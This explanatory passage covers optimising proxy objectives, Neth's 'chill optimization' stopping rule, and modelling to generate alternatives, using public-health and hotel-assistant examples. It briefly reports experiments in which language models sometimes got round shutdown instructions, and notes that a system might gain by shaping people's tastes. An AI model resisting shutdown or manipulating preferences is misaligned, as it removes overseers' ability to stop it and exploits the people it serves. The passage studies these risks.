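| Feature | Start | First rule: count revenue | Second rule: count revenue and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 3.6 | 5 |
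| Engagement quality | 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Content diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| True value | 18 | 19.2 | 20 |

Under the first rule, revenue and engagement quality end up equally sensitive, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain from counting either one alone. The second rule reaches the maximum of 20 in a single step.

Both rules work only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its objective. In his paper on proxies, Neth objects that the rules also require information people don't have. Any feature might become the most sensitive, so people must be able to measure them all, including community well-being. To calculate sensitivities, they must also measure true value, and if they could do all this they would hardly need a proxy. His earlier objection to holding features constant applies to the second rule too.

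The objection is weaker against the first rule when the proxy counts only one feature, because people then only need to know which feature matters most at the moment. People in a city whose schools have been closed for months may be able to tell that schooling now matters more than a further fall in infections, without assigning a number to either.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If they notice that things are getting worse overall, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. Unlike the rules for stopping training early, chill optimization relies on people's judgement, so nobody has to estimate how far the proxy is from the true goal.

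In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, true value rose at first, then fell as the system gave up beauty. People following the rule who checked after each unit of beauty lost would notice the first fall and stop at 6.00, no better off than when they started. If the harm took one more unit to become visible, they would stop at 5.17. Stopping limits the loss but doesn't undo it, and a single drastic decision like full closure may have no early stage at which people could notice the harm.

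People may also misjudge the system's effects. A recession could make residents worse off while the health office's system was helping them, or an economic boom could hide the harm it was doing. The system also has to let people shut it down. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes got round a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Neth says it is unclear how much of such resistance is role-play. He thinks making systems accept shutdown is still probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

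All these methods become harder if people's preferences change, though such changes could also give a system a reason to keep asking. If a year without contact widened the hotel assistant's range of 10 to 30 back to −10 to 50, asking would again be worth 0.8 points more than booking. But the assistant would need a model of how Alice's tastes change, and that model could be wrong too. Neth points out that a system that can influence those tastes might gain by making them easier to satisfy. How a system should keep updating its beliefs when the possibilities themselves change is an open problem, according to Benavoli and colleagues.

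### Showing people several near-best options

A system can also leave the final choice to people, however certain it is of its own ranking. Planners of energy systems and public projects do this with a method called *modelling to generate alternatives*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find the plan with the best score.
2. Decide how much of that score to give up, say 5%, and keep only plans that score at least that well.
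3. Among those, search for the plan that differs most from the ones already found.
4. Repeat until there are enough different plans to show people.

In the health office's budget example, the best plan spent everything on testing and avoided 300 infections. With a 5% tolerance, the method would next generate a plan that spends everything on vaccination and avoids 290. Since the score is linear, every mixture of the two is also within 5% of the best. An official who saw only the first plan would not know that all the ways to divide the money score almost the same. Knowing this, the official could keep the vaccination clinics open because they also detect other illnesses.

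Real problems can be just as flat near the top. Stigler's diet, for example, cost only 0.6% more than the cheapest one possible.

The method could also have prevented full closure. Partial closure scores 50 on the proxy and full closure scores 55, so a tolerance of 10% would put both on the list, and someone who considered wages and schooling could choose partial closure. A tolerance of 5% would have listed only full closure. Nobody can tell from the scores which tolerance is wide enough. A search among nearly optimal diets would have missed all the dieticians' low-cost diets, because they cost at least twice as much as the cheapest diet.

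More fundamentally, the same proxy decides which plans make the list. If "stop testing" has a proxy score of 100 and vaccination has 60, vaccination makes the list only if the office will give up 40% of the best score. A narrower search might instead offer several ways of recording fewer infections, such as closing the test centres, shortening their hours or charging for tests. These plans look different, but none makes anyone healthier. The search can vary only the quantities in the model, so it can't target plans that do better on something the model leaves out.
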